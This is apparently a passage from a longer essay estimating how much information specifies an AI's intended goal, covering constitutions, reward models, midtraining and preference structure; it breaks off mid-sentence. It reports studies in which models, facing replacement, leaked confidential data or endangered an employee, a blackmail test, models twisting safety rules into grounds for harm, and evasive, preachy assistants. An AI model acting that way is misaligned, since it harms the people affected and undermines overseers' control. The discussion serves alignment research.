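The 2022 constitution covered only harmlessness. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues still used 135,296 human comparisons, and the assistant that wrote the critiques had also learned from human helpfulness judgements. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The trained model's description length is therefore at most about 142,000 bits, nearly all of which come from human labels.

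For harmlessness alone, the constitution did reduce the information people had to supply. Anthropic's first assistant had learned from roughly 44,000 comparisons about harm, while the written lists take about a sixth as many bits as there were comparisons. Crowdworkers still judged the constitution-trained assistant significantly more harmless than one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm, without a large loss in helpfulness.

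The comparison somewhat favored the constitution, because the older labels reflected a different standard from the one used in the test. The crowdworkers who supplied the original labels rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant learned to say things like "I can't answer that". For the later test, Anthropic told its crowdworkers to prefer replies that engaged with the request and explained the objection. Part of the constitution's advantage is that developers can change a standard by editing a sentence, whereas changing it through labels means collecting them again.

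Much of the constitution's text may have been unnecessary. Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles and found no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of the rewritten replies, though they expected more principles to make the replies more varied. *C3AI* (2025) trained a model on 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles, selected through a statistical analysis of 300 conversations. If many principles restate one another, even a few thousand bits is more than the feedback model needed.

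Some of the wording did matter. With too much training, the assistant became harsh, or reassured people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage preachy and over-reactive responses, which seemed to help. They had to notice that the model's concept of harmlessness included preachiness and write a few words against it, but they didn't have to define it. A constitution developed this way is partly a list of corrections to the model's defaults, and its length depends on how many corrections that model needs.

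### A single general principle

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to replace the list with one idea, "do what's best for humanity" (27 characters). They used nine wordings of it, totaling about 980 characters, and picked one at random for each comparison.

They first generated 97,706 questions that might reveal troubling traits in an AI, such as a stated desire for power or survival. A small assistant wrote two answers to each question, and a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters chose between them using one of the nine wordings. They then trained a reward model on these choices. For comparison, they trained another reward model using principles written for five such traits, four for each.

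On some traits, the general reward model did nearly as well as the specialised one. It did worst on an AI's insistence on having its own identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It did better at detecting ordinary harmful language than a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harm.

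Kundu and colleagues then trained assistants with the shorter text. Without human helpfulness data in the reward model, the assistant grew evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Adding 97,706 human comparisons about helpfulness produced an assistant about as helpful as one trained under the 2022 comparison principles, and nearly as harmless. Cutting the text from 2,300 bits to about 1,000 therefore had little effect on performance.

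The nine wordings are more specific than the slogan. Several are about which response puts humanity's good above the AI's own interests, or which poses less of a threat to humanity, and the test questions covered the same topics. The training questions were also derived from 44 that people wrote about the five traits. This choice of questions focused the reward model on AI ambition, and that information is in the prompts.

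Model size made more difference than the length of the text. Kundu and colleagues trained reward models of five sizes, using the same text, questions and labels for each. Models with 52 billion parameters or fewer struggled with most of the traits, although they learned to recognise harmless responses fairly well, and performance jumped at 175 billion. That difference must come from the larger model itself, since a thousand bits of text were enough to specify the goal for it but not for the smaller models.

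Kundu and colleagues called this reliance on the reader "a potentially huge problem". The AI decides what is good for humanity, and they expected its interpretation to depend on its pretraining data and vary with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI training with legal interpretation, adds that the model may favour perspectives common in its training data in ways that are hard to detect before release.

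### A prompt distilled into the parameters

Both of these assistants relied on human comparisons to stay helpful. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had earlier shaped an assistant's behavior with text alone. Two of them wrote fourteen fictional conversations, 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. A pretrained model given these conversations before a user's request tends to continue in the same manner.

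They then trained this manner into the model's parameters, so that it no longer needed the prompt. Let *C* be the conversations and *X* ordinary text from a large corpus. The original model *p*₀ predicts *X* after reading *C*, and training adjusts a copy *p*_θ to make the same predictions without reading *C*, by minimising

*D*(*p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*_θ(*X*)).

The quantity *D*, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode text from the first model using the second model's predictions. It is zero when the two models' predictions match exactly. The procedure is called context distillation.

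Training on the conversations themselves would have a different effect from distillation. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next, whereas a model trained on the list predicts text that looks like the list and doesn't immediately predict 64. Distillation preserves the effect of having the text in context, where it serves as a premise for what follows.

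Prompting with the fourteen conversations improved the larger models' accuracy on about two hundred test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and made their output less toxic. Versions distilled to work without the prompt did about as well on many tests, though contractors preferred the model with the actual prompt about 53 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose even on the questions about harm, although none of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The model apparently generalised from the assistant's character in the conversations to refusing such requests.

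Since the procedure uses no human labels, the developers added no more information than the prompt contains. At about six characters per word, including spaces, and one bit per character, 4,600 words is about 27,000 bits. Anyone with the original model, the corpus and the code could rebuild the distilled assistant from a file of that size. The result was modest, and Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to produce fully aligned behaviour. Still, a general disposition to avoid harm emerged from a prompt that never describes that disposition.

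### Compressing comparisons into principles

Constitutional AI uses written principles to generate comparisons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from human comparisons and searches for a list of at most *n* principles that lets a language model reproduce the human choices as accurately as possible. The program shows a language model one comparison at a time and asks for principles that would explain the choice. It then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the choices, and retains the best.

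The main test used 65 comparisons to find the principles and another 65 to check them. On ordinary human preferences, a model given the resulting constitution did about as well as the same model told only to pick the better output. The constitution added almost nothing because the model could already predict what people like.

Findeis and colleagues then reversed every label, so that the worse response counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with only 27 per cent of the reversed labels without a constitution, and with 66 per cent when given one extracted from the reversed data. Reversing the choices it made without a constitution would have matched about 73 per cent. Specifying that reversal takes one bit, so the extracted principles, which ran to hundreds of characters, improved agreement less than a single bit could have.

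These constitutions also don't compress the data in the strict sense, at least when the data set is this small. Predictions that are 66 per cent accurate reduce the information needed to encode each label from 1 bit to about 0.93. A 500-character constitution would therefore have to be applied to nearly 7,000 comparisons before it saved more bits than it used, and 65 comparisons save only about five. Findeis and colleagues call the compression "lossy" and point out that it isn't unique. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) attributes some of the loss to the first step, because a principle that explains a single choice often fails to represent the rest of the data, and weak proposals can displace better ones.

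The same constitution raised GPT-4o to 66 per cent, but the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with it. Performance fell less when the constitution was transferred to Anthropic's Claude models.

### What the reader supplies

One of the 2022 comparison principles uses Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi as examples of good and wise people, and has the model choose the response that sounds more like them. The two names take about thirty characters. A model that had never encountered either man would learn from them only that two such people existed, but a model that has read their speeches and biographies can draw on a detailed picture of how each spoke, what he opposed and what he would have refused to do. The bits in that picture are in the model, so a character count leaves them out. Supporters and critics of the pointer reply disagree about whether those bits belong to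 the goal's information content.

The length of a constitution therefore depends on how much its writers trust the reader. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version rests on faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and that OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement where their instructions don't address the situation. OpenAI could probably drop the style guidance because newer models can work out a suitable style from context, not because its goal had become less complex.

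Anthropic had a similar reason for writing more. Claude had struggled to apply the older guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The January 2026 document moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026). Anthropic uses it both to generate training data and to rank responses. One company removed detail and the other added explanation, but both hoped their models would judge unlisted cases better. Neither change is much evidence of how many bits are needed to specify the intended goal.

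### Documents read before fine-tuning

A model can also learn about the intended goal before developers train its behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model learns to predict machine-written documents about its specification. It then trains on example conversations.

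The simplest experiment used two specifications that contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but gave different reasons for them. In one, the model favours things that are affordable and accessible. In the other, it favours things associated with American culture. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, were each trained on documents about a different specification. Both were then trained on the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences.

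The copies learned different values. The first preferred more affordable items in areas the fine-tuning did not cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the corresponding value less strongly, so the fine-tuning also contributed.

However, the cheese conversations fit both values equally well, so a million more of them would have conveyed zero bits about which was intended. That information came from the documents, so counting only the bits in the fine-tuning data would give the same total for two different goals.

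Li and colleagues then ran a more serious test, in which a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage equanimity. The fine-tuning used single-turn conversations that were very different from the test. The table gives the share of cases in which the models took harmful actions.

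| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combination.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the documents reduce the need for fine-tuning data, keeping the documents at 41 million tokens and varying the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to reach comparable performance. Qwen3 needed about 60 times less, or 10 times less when the examples included written-out reasoning. The advantage may shrink with enough data, since Qwen3 trained on many examples with reasoning approached zero misconduct with or without the documents.

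The fine-tuning set could shrink by a factor of 40 without changing the goal because another stage of training had already supplied information about it. The 41 million tokens contain fewer than 41 million independent facts about the goal, since the model that wrote the documents could produce them again from the specification and the writing instructions. But the documents also contain that model's interpretation of the specification, which passes to the model trained on them.

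Ordinary pretraining may have a similar effect without anyone intending it, because the web contains published constitutions and much discussion of how AI assistants do and should behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether such material shapes a model's later behavior and found that its influence was limited.

The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, describing AIs that face a temptation and behave well, another on the same number of documents in which the AIs behave badly, and the third on neither set. They then trained all three in reasoning, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, without any safety training.

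On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the model given examples of good behaviour scored highest and the model given examples of misbehaviour scored lowest, as expected. On a more varied set of conversational tests, these two models mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the model given neither. The model given examples of misbehaviour did better on one benchmark, and the model given examples of good behaviour did better on a blackmail test. On tests of models acting as agents, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable.

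The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Li and colleagues' documents explained a specification and the reasons behind it, whereas OpenAI's were fictional scenarios. More importantly, Li and colleagues followed the documents with demonstrations of the intended conduct, and found that the documents had far less effect without them. OpenAI followed its documents with training in mathematics and code, which gave the model no chance to connect what it had read with how it should behave. The OpenAI researchers suggest that both kinds of document may simply have made the subject of alignment more salient. If so, the models retained the topic but not whether the AI in the story did the right thing, which was the difference between the two sets. Text can fail to affect a model's goals, so its length is again only an upper limit on the information it contributes to them.

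### Cases the text leaves open

Written principles often conflict, and a list of them doesn't determine how to resolve the conflicts. To measure how much this matters, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, extracted constitutions of about thirty principles from three collections of human preferences and applied each constitution in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, a model chose a response under each principle separately, and the majority choice won. The two procedures agreed on only 73 per cent of comparisons.

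Much of a principle's meaning also depended on the model interpreting it. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a comparison, they agreed 73 per cent of the time on which response it favoured. A single model agreed with itself about 81 per cent of the time, so some of the disagreement between models was just inconsistency.

If two procedures agree 73 per cent of the time, someone who knows the text and the first procedure's choice still lacks up to 0.84 bits of information about the second's choice, compared with one bit if the choices were independent. Supplying that information case by case for a hundred thousand comparisons would take up to about 84,000 bits. The sentence "let the majority of principles decide" takes only about 40 bits and settles every comparison, once a model has interpreted each principle. Specifying how a particular language model weighs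 principles against one another could take far more, unless one already has that model.

The figures probably overstate the gaps in a constitution that people write carefully. A program extracted these principles from noisy choices, and even the language model that read the whole list predicted only about 65 per cent of the human choices. When Clifford and colleagues discarded weak principles and had a model rewrite doubtful ones using counterexamples, agreement between the two procedures rose from 73 to 78 per cent, so better wording closed part of the gap.

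Li and colleagues found a more troubling kind of gap in a specification that people designed. With only five bare rules, models could reinterpret their own safety policies as grounds for harmful actions, and Qwen2.5 did so in 20 per cent of cases. Expanding the rules into many sub-rules reduced this to 12 per cent. Explaining the reasons for the rules instead reduced it to 2 per cent. The explanations ruled out more of the unwanted readings than the sub-rules did, although the two texts were about the same length and the models received equal amounts of training data.

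Examples can fill gaps too, if they concern cases that readers would otherwise get wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples in OpenAI's document, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. In Shannon's terms, even a long example conveys almost no information if the reader could have predicted its answer, so the informative examples are those on which competent readers disagree.

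Most of the missing bits are therefore in the model that interprets the text. Developers don't have to write them down as long as they keep the same model and are content with its interpretations. If they give the same constitution to a different model, they may get a different goal. The original character count omits, among other things, the extra text they would need to prevent that.

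## What small reward models show

Developers use labels and constitutions in training, and one of the things training produces is a reward model, a file of known size that scores any response. If a small file scores responses as the developers would, the goal behind the scores has a short description. Part of the case that intended goals are simple is that reward models seem to be small.

### Millidge's argument

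Millidge argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. The main evidence is that developers often get a working reward model by adding a small network, or just one linear layer, to a capable language model, with little effort spent on training. Language models also seem to tell ethical from unethical conduct about as well as people do.

Millidge makes four other points. An AI that is unsure how good an outcome would be can usually do fine by assuming it is bad, but one that is unsure how to act has no such safe default. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. People fail to get what they want more often than they mistake a bad outcome for a good one. Young children know what they want long before they are good at getting it.

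These four concern how hard it is to act well, but even a short program can perform a hard task. For example, a program that checks proofs needs only a few extra lines to find them, by running through all possible texts in order of length and stopping at the first one that passes. For most interesting theorems, it would never finish in practice. A simplicity prior counts only a program's length and ignores this difference in running time, which leaves the small reward models to consider.

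Millidge also thinks that models pick up human values during pretraining, because people write about them so much, and that the reward model therefore gets them with almost no extra training. Supporters of the pointer reply could accept this, since they too think the concepts come from pretraining.

### The head and the network beneath it

A reward model begins as a pretrained network. Developers remove the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next token, and replace it with a new layer called the head. Given a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the network computes a list of *d* numbers, *h*(*x*, *y*), and the head turns the list into a score:

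*r*(*x*, *y*) = *w* · *h*(*x*, *y*) + *b*.

The dot means that the head multiplies each of the *d* numbers by its weight in *w* and adds the results. The constant *b* adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences between scores. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that a preference is therefore a direction in a space of *d* dimensions.

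For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, *d* is 4,096. At 16 bits per weight, the head takes 65,536 bits, or eight kilobytes, which is almost exactly the length of Stiennon and colleagues' label list. The whole network has eight billion parameters and takes 16 gigabytes, about two million times as much as the head.

"Small" therefore describes the head. But the head's eight kilobytes can't be interpreted without the network, because the order and scale of the numbers in *h* are arbitrary results of its training. The same weights attached to a different network of the same width would produce useless scores. The head's length therefore limits only the description length given the network.

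Preference training also usually changes the network itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual method, which starts from pretrained parameters and uses the preference data to adjust both the network and the head. The eight kilobytes don't include these changes to the network, although developers can restrict them to low-rank updates that take up much less space than the network.

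Skipping the step is one way to find out how much it matters. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained reward models from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, freezing the network in some and training all of it in others. The frozen version had a nonlinear head, which can compute more than a weighted sum. The table gives the percentage of comparisons on which each reward model chose the preferred response. The second test, HHH-Alignment, covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and its prompts and responses differ from those used in training.

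| Training | Pairs | Similar comparisons | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.6 |
| Head only | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| Whole network | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| Whole network | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| Whole network, keeping its ability to write | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| Whole network, keeping its ability to write | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 |

Ten times as much data did not improve the frozen network. An accuracy of 63.8 per cent corresponds to about 0.06 bits of information per choice, and 72.1 per cent corresponds to about 0.15 bits. Yang and colleagues concluded that the pretrained features are not enough by themselves.

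The last two rows complicate that conclusion. In those runs, the network was also trained to keep assigning high probability to the preferred responses as text, which kept it from losing what it had learned in pretraining. With 40,000 pairs, this added more than eight points on HHH-Alignment, whereas ordinary training improved by only three points when given ten times as much data. Much of what a reward model needs for unfamiliar cases evidently comes from pretraining, even if a head can't extract all of it directly.

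A test on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gave a similar result for frozen networks. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a linear head on a frozen model with 2.6 billion parameters. The head picked the preferred reply 61.5 per cent of the time, and a small nonlinear network scored 64.9 per cent. Always picking the longer reply scored 51.8 per cent. The signal is weak, even allowing for noisy labels that keep any method from scoring close to 100 per cent.

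Kirin's first version reported 84.5 per cent accuracy for the linear head and 95.2 per cent for a more elaborate one. These results seemed to show that a frozen model contains human preferences almost ready to use, but the elaborate head had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. In Kirin's rerun of the test, the elaborate head's accuracy was 94.9 per cent in the original order and 19.2 per cent with the replies swapped.

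Other evidence suggests that most of the network contributes to the judgement. *reward-lens* (2026) applied the head of a trained reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, to the network's state after each of its 32 layers. The score gap between the better and the worse response reached half its final size only about 90 per cent of the way through. The head was trained for the last layer, so it may miss information that earlier layers store in another form. But *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), which compares internal states without using a head, also finds that the states for preferred and rejected responses grow further apart with depth.

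### A ceiling for a complete reward model

A complete reward model gives a limit that takes no network as given. One of the smallest good ones is the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. At 16 bits per parameter,

*K*(scoring function) ≤ 0.6 billion × 16 = 9.6 billion bits,

plus the short program that runs the network. This is 1.2 gigabytes. It covers the head, the network and everything the network knows, including the vocabulary and grammar it needs to read a response at all.

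Networks probably don't use all 16 bits of each parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much small GPT-style models can store by training them on random strings. Each token was drawn uniformly from a list of 2,048, so it carried exactly 11 bits, and with no patterns to learn, the models could only memorize the strings. The researchers calculated the amount stored as the total bits in the strings minus the bits needed to encode them with the trained model's help. As they added strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Giving each parameter 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra space went unused.

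At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest Skywork model holds about 2.2 billion bits, or 270 megabytes. This is an estimate, not a strict limit like the 1.2 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues got the 3.6 figure by training models with at most 20 million parameters on random strings, and it is a lower bound on capacity because training may not find the best way to store data.

The figure also depends on what a network has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from experiments with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in networks that memorised random labels. Those values would give 150 and 60 megabytes. Even 60 megabytes is 480 million bits, roughly the size of 480 novels stored as compressed text.

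A ceiling that high is not evidence that the intended goal is simple or that it is complex. Most of the file may have nothing to do with the goal. Liu and colleagues trained the model on 26 million comparisons, whose labels come to 26 million bits, about 1 per cent of the 270 megabytes. The rest of the file can hold what the network learned from text.

### What a larger reward model gets right

An upper limit on the information in a scoring function is also an upper limit for the intended goal only if the scores are right. Liu and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the same comparisons and tested them on seven benchmarks. The table gives the models' average scores in per cent, along with their scores on two parts of RewardBench 2, a demanding benchmark where a reward model must pick the best of several responses.

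| Base network | Size at 16 bits | Seven-benchmark average | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.2 GB | 70.9 | 58.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4 GB | 75.2 | 65.8 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 GB | 77.8 | 77.3 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16 GB | 79.3 | 79.8 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 GB | 72.3 | 60.9 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 GB | 77.1 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 85.8 | 84.6 | 96.7 |

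Accuracy rises with size in both families. The factuality column suggests that this is because larger models know more facts, not because the goal takes gigabytes to specify. To prefer the true answer, a reward model has to know which answer is true, and storing facts takes parameters. The instruction to prefer true answers stays the same length however many facts there are. The smallest model already does fairly well on safety, where it needs fewer facts, although its error rate there is still more than twice that of the 8B Qwen model.

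A reward model's score depends on more than its size. The two 8B models have files of the same size and learned from the same comparisons, but their averages differ by 6.5 points, so what the base network had already learned made a large difference. The 1.7B model also outscored the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8.

Better data explain much of that last result. In a preliminary run, an 8B model overtook the 70B one after about 290,000 comparisons. But when Liu and colleagues added 12 million comparisons without checking them, or 12 million bits by a simple label count, the reward model did no better than the one they had started from.

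Careful human work raised the average score most. People who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points, while people who also had written guidelines for each comparison, search engines and other tools raised it by 3.2. Comparisons that language models had filtered without human examples added 0.1. Machines, guided by the human judgements, produced most of the 26 million final labels.

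These scores cover only ordinary responses, so they don't show how well a reward model performs when an assistant has learned to exploit its errors. Even the best model in the table may therefore be an imperfect description of what its developers want.

### Preference training before the preference data

Developers can train a reward model on public signs of what people like before they use their own comparisons. Askell and colleagues did this with millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, such as a popular and an unpopular answer to the same question, or an article before and after an editor removed vandalism. They called this stage preference model pretraining and then trained on small amounts of data on summaries, common sense and ethics.

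With only 500 pairs of the final data, the extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters and did nothing for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. The stage helped even when the public data had little obvious connection to the final task.

Askell and colleagues split up each public pair, made two copies of each text, tagged one "good" and the other "bad", and trained the model to score the correctly tagged copy higher. This beat training on the original rankings by about five percentage points at 500 final pairs and two points at 5,000. They suspected that a model trained on rankings learns one community's ranking too firmly and then has to unlearn it. With tags, the model apparently learned mainly what a judgement of quality is, and what it learned about which texts are good stayed easier to change.

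The result draws on millions of bits from the public pairs as well as 500 bits from the final 500 labels. The people who produced the public pairs were also expressing preferences. Bai and colleagues gave their reward model a preliminary round of training on pairs like these.

### A few directions that carry much of the preference

If preferences varied in thousands of independent ways, a reward model would need many numbers to represent them. Several studies have looked for a smaller set of numbers, usually with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which data points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.

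Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, applied principal component analysis to one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. The task was to pick the more pleasant of two short scenarios, such as eating an apple and eating a pod of laundry detergent. The first component alone gave the right answer 73.9 per cent of the time. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6 per cent after training on the full set of labelled examples. With 300 components instead of one, accuracy rose to 81.8 per cent.

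With one component, the labels determined only which end of the direction was pleasant, which takes one bit, and where to put a threshold. The rest of the information came from the embedding model and from the scenarios, which people had written to differ in pleasantness. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of texts was a form of supervision. If the scenarios had differed mainly in length, the first component would presumably have been length.

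Luo and colleagues did the same with about 550,000 preference comparisons, using the difference between the two responses' vectors. On a network built on Llama 3 8B, the first component scored 86.9 per cent on the original RewardBench, slightly better than the 86.2 per cent scored by a head trained in the usual way. Choosing one of the first 100 components and its direction takes fewer than eight bits. When they combined components to suit particular tastes, such as humour or scientific rigour, using more than 100 brought no further gain.

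However, that network was already a reward model. Earlier preference training had made the difference between good and bad responses its main source of variation, and the analysis recovered that difference. On a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had not been trained as a reward model, an ordinary head reached 75.9 per cent, while a mixture of components weighted using 15 examples from each part of the benchmark reached 83.0.

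Preferences also look compact when they are put into words. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain about 18,000 choices that people had made between chatbot responses, which produced 4,469 distinct reasons. After they grouped similar reasons and dropped the rare groups, 21 categories, such as clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, covered more than 89 per cent of the reasons. This figure measures how many reasons fit the categories, not how many choices the categories predict. "Clarity" alone covers 474 reasons, and applying it requires knowing what makes a legal summary clear and what makes a piece of code clear.

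*From Weights to Words* (2026), a newer study, found less compression. It tested 15 named dimensions of chatbot responses, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance. Together they accounted for 14.4 per cent of the variation between alternative responses. The best possible 15 directions would have captured a little less than twice as much, still missing most of the variation. For wines, 15 dimensions such as acidity and sweetness accounted for 53 per cent.

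The two sets of results are compatible, because responses can differ in many ways while people's overall preference depends on only one or a few of them. But in each case the short description works because a trained network, or a reader who knows what clarity is, supplies the direction's meaning. Given the network and a suitable collection of texts, a program can compute the components without labels, and a few bits are then enough to choose among them.

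### Values inherited from the base model

If most of a reward model's information about values comes from its pretrained network, two models built on different networks and trained on the same comparisons should sometimes differ in what they rate as good. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found such differences.

The study tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. Each model scored possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

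Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as expected if the models really differ in what they favour. The differences were medium-sized. When the comparison covered all the words the two families share, not just those in the dictionary, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring answers included on average five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models' top ten averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. An earlier study compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

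Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the base models, which showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to each word, even before any post-training. The researchers then expressed the difference as a reward. In the standard theory of RLHF, fine-tuning multiplies the base model's probability for each response by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. Running that calculation backwards gives, for any two models π₁ and π₂, the reward that would turn the first into the second:

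*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π₂(*y* | *x*) / π₁(*y* | *x*)) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where β sets the scale. In practice they weighted each word by its average probability under the two models, so that words neither model would ever say didn't dominate. On the question about the greatest thing, the reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting mark, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

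They also trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same data with the same settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another source, the gap shrank as the data increased, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the models close together. A third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma. Its gap with the other two remained after more than 100,000 comparisons, and seemed to widen with the 77,000-comparison set.

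The reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained to keep their ability to write still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. That may be a side effect of the method, because whatever preserves useful knowledge from pretraining could also preserve biases from it. The new runs also used low-rank updates, which restrict how a network can change, so training without that restriction might need less data.

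A hundred thousand comparisons carry up to 100,000 bits, far more than are needed to specify how love should rank against freedom. But few comparisons of chatbot responses bear on that question, so the reward model's ranking of the two comes largely from its base network. The same labels can therefore specify somewhat different goals depending on whether the base network is Llama or Gemma.

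## How much information fine-tuning adds to a pretrained model

Reward models get many of their preferences from the pretrained networks they are built on, and the same could be true of the assistants trained with them. One way to test this is to measure how much information fine-tuning adds. If a short program can turn a pretrained model into a good performer, the length of that program is an upper limit on the number of bits the pretrained model lacked. Researchers have recently measured this for skills such as arithmetic, translation and following simple instructions.

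### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues used only 1,000 examples to turn a pretrained model into LIMA, which followed instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. "Alignment" here means fitting a model to a task, not giving it good values.

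Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, considered the hypothesis too vague to settle because neither its supporters nor its critics had defined "knowledge" or "capability" precisely. Some supporters stressed that a model needs few examples, others that few parameters have to change, and others that a good prompt can be enough without training. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning, which they would not expect if the model already had the capability.

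### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced these words with program lengths. A task *T* consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance δ is

*C*(*T* at δ) = the length of the shortest program whose average score on *T* is at least δ.

If the program may also read the parameters θ of a model, the shortest length becomes *C*(*T* at δ | θ). The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

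*I*(*T* at δ; θ) = *C*(*T* at δ) − *C*(*T* at δ | θ).

Under the hypothesis, the first length is large and the second is small for many useful tasks. "Small" has no principled cut-off, so the researchers plotted the score against program length.

Task complexity allows any program that reaches a given score on a set of problems, however it works, whereas ordinary description length requires a program to reproduce an object exactly. A program that solves 90 per cent of the problems may be far shorter than one that solves 99 per cent.

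A program can always ignore the model, and the limit for the novel and the library also applies to tasks, so

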